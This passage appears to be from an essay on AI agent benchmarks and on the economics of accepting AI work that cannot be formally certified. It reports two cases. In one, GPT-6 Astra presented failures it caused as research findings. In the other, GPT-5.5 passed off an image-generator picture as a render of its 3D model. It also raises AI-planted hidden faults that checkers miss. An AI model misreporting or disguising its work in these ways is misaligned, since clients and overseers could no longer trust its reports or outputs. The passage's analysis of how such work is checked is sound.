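The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise is due to agents having more time, software and feedback. In the first round, they had an hour per project and little relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft.

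Kremer's multiplication may also help explain the steep climb. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets ten independent requirements. An agent that meets each one 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets each 91.5% of the time completes about 41%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how moderate progress on every requirement can look like a sudden jump in the share of projects completed.

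A similar effect appears in office work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks and scored them by the standards it applies to employees. The leading models met 65% of the requirements, report Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, but every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. A month later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

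### What the scores say about checkability

Once a piece of work exists, people can often evaluate it even if nobody could formally specify it. Nobody has a formal specification of a good advertisement, for example, so no certificate is possible, but people can judge one fairly consistently. In the Remote Labor Index, pairs of judges agreed 94% of the time and needed an average of only 11 minutes per project.

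Replacing those people with a program is harder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on earlier AI models. The judge ranked newer models in the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. People had therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model but was made with an image generator. Someone had to open the 3D model to discover that it was crude and misshapen.

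The judges in that case were looking for work that a client would accept, and 11 minutes is enough to notice a poor drawing but not a hidden weakness in a building or a program. The 41.3% score therefore doesn't measure how often judges would miss a fault that an AI had planted.

The score also doesn't measure the share of value that certificates can't cover. The index leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client. It also leaves out most back-end programming, because its judges can't easily view the result in a web browser, although back-end code is some of the easiest work to specify formally. The projects also arrive with a complete brief, so somebody has already decided what to make. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even with very high scores, people would shift their time towards planning, delegating and checking, and whole jobs would not be automated.

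### The rising price of insisting on certificates

An owner who accepts only certified work gives up the value of any uncertified work. Professionals charged a total of $143,991 for the 240 projects. In October 2025 the best agent completed projects worth $1,720, so a rule against uncertified work would have cost the owner very little. If the 41.3% of projects that Fable 5.2 completed had average prices, they were worth about $59,500, or 35 times as much, before subtracting the cost of running the AI.

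Suppose a hidden fault in the batch would cost the owner $10 million. In 2025, an owner who cared only about money should have refused the work if the chance of such a fault was above 1,720/10,000,000, or about one in 5,800. By November 2026, the same reasoning would justify accepting a risk of up to one in 170. The work has become more useful without necessarily becoming safer, and a more capable AI may be better at hiding faults. If other people would bear some of the $10 million loss, the owner may accept even more risk. Competition also pushes companies to accept risk, because a company that insists on certificates has to match the prices of companies that don't.

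Certificates are also getting faster to produce. Claude agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August, and Anthropic reports that its new models did it in 30 hours. Wherever a specification exists, this narrows the difference in cost between certified and uncertified work. For a shared cryptographic library, the extra cost may soon be trivial compared with the damage a fault could do. An advertisement cannot be certified, but a bad one does little harm. The difficult decisions concern work such as redesigning how a hospital or a power grid operates. Uncertified AI may soon offer large savings there, but nobody can write down everything the result must satisfy, and a hidden fault could kill people.
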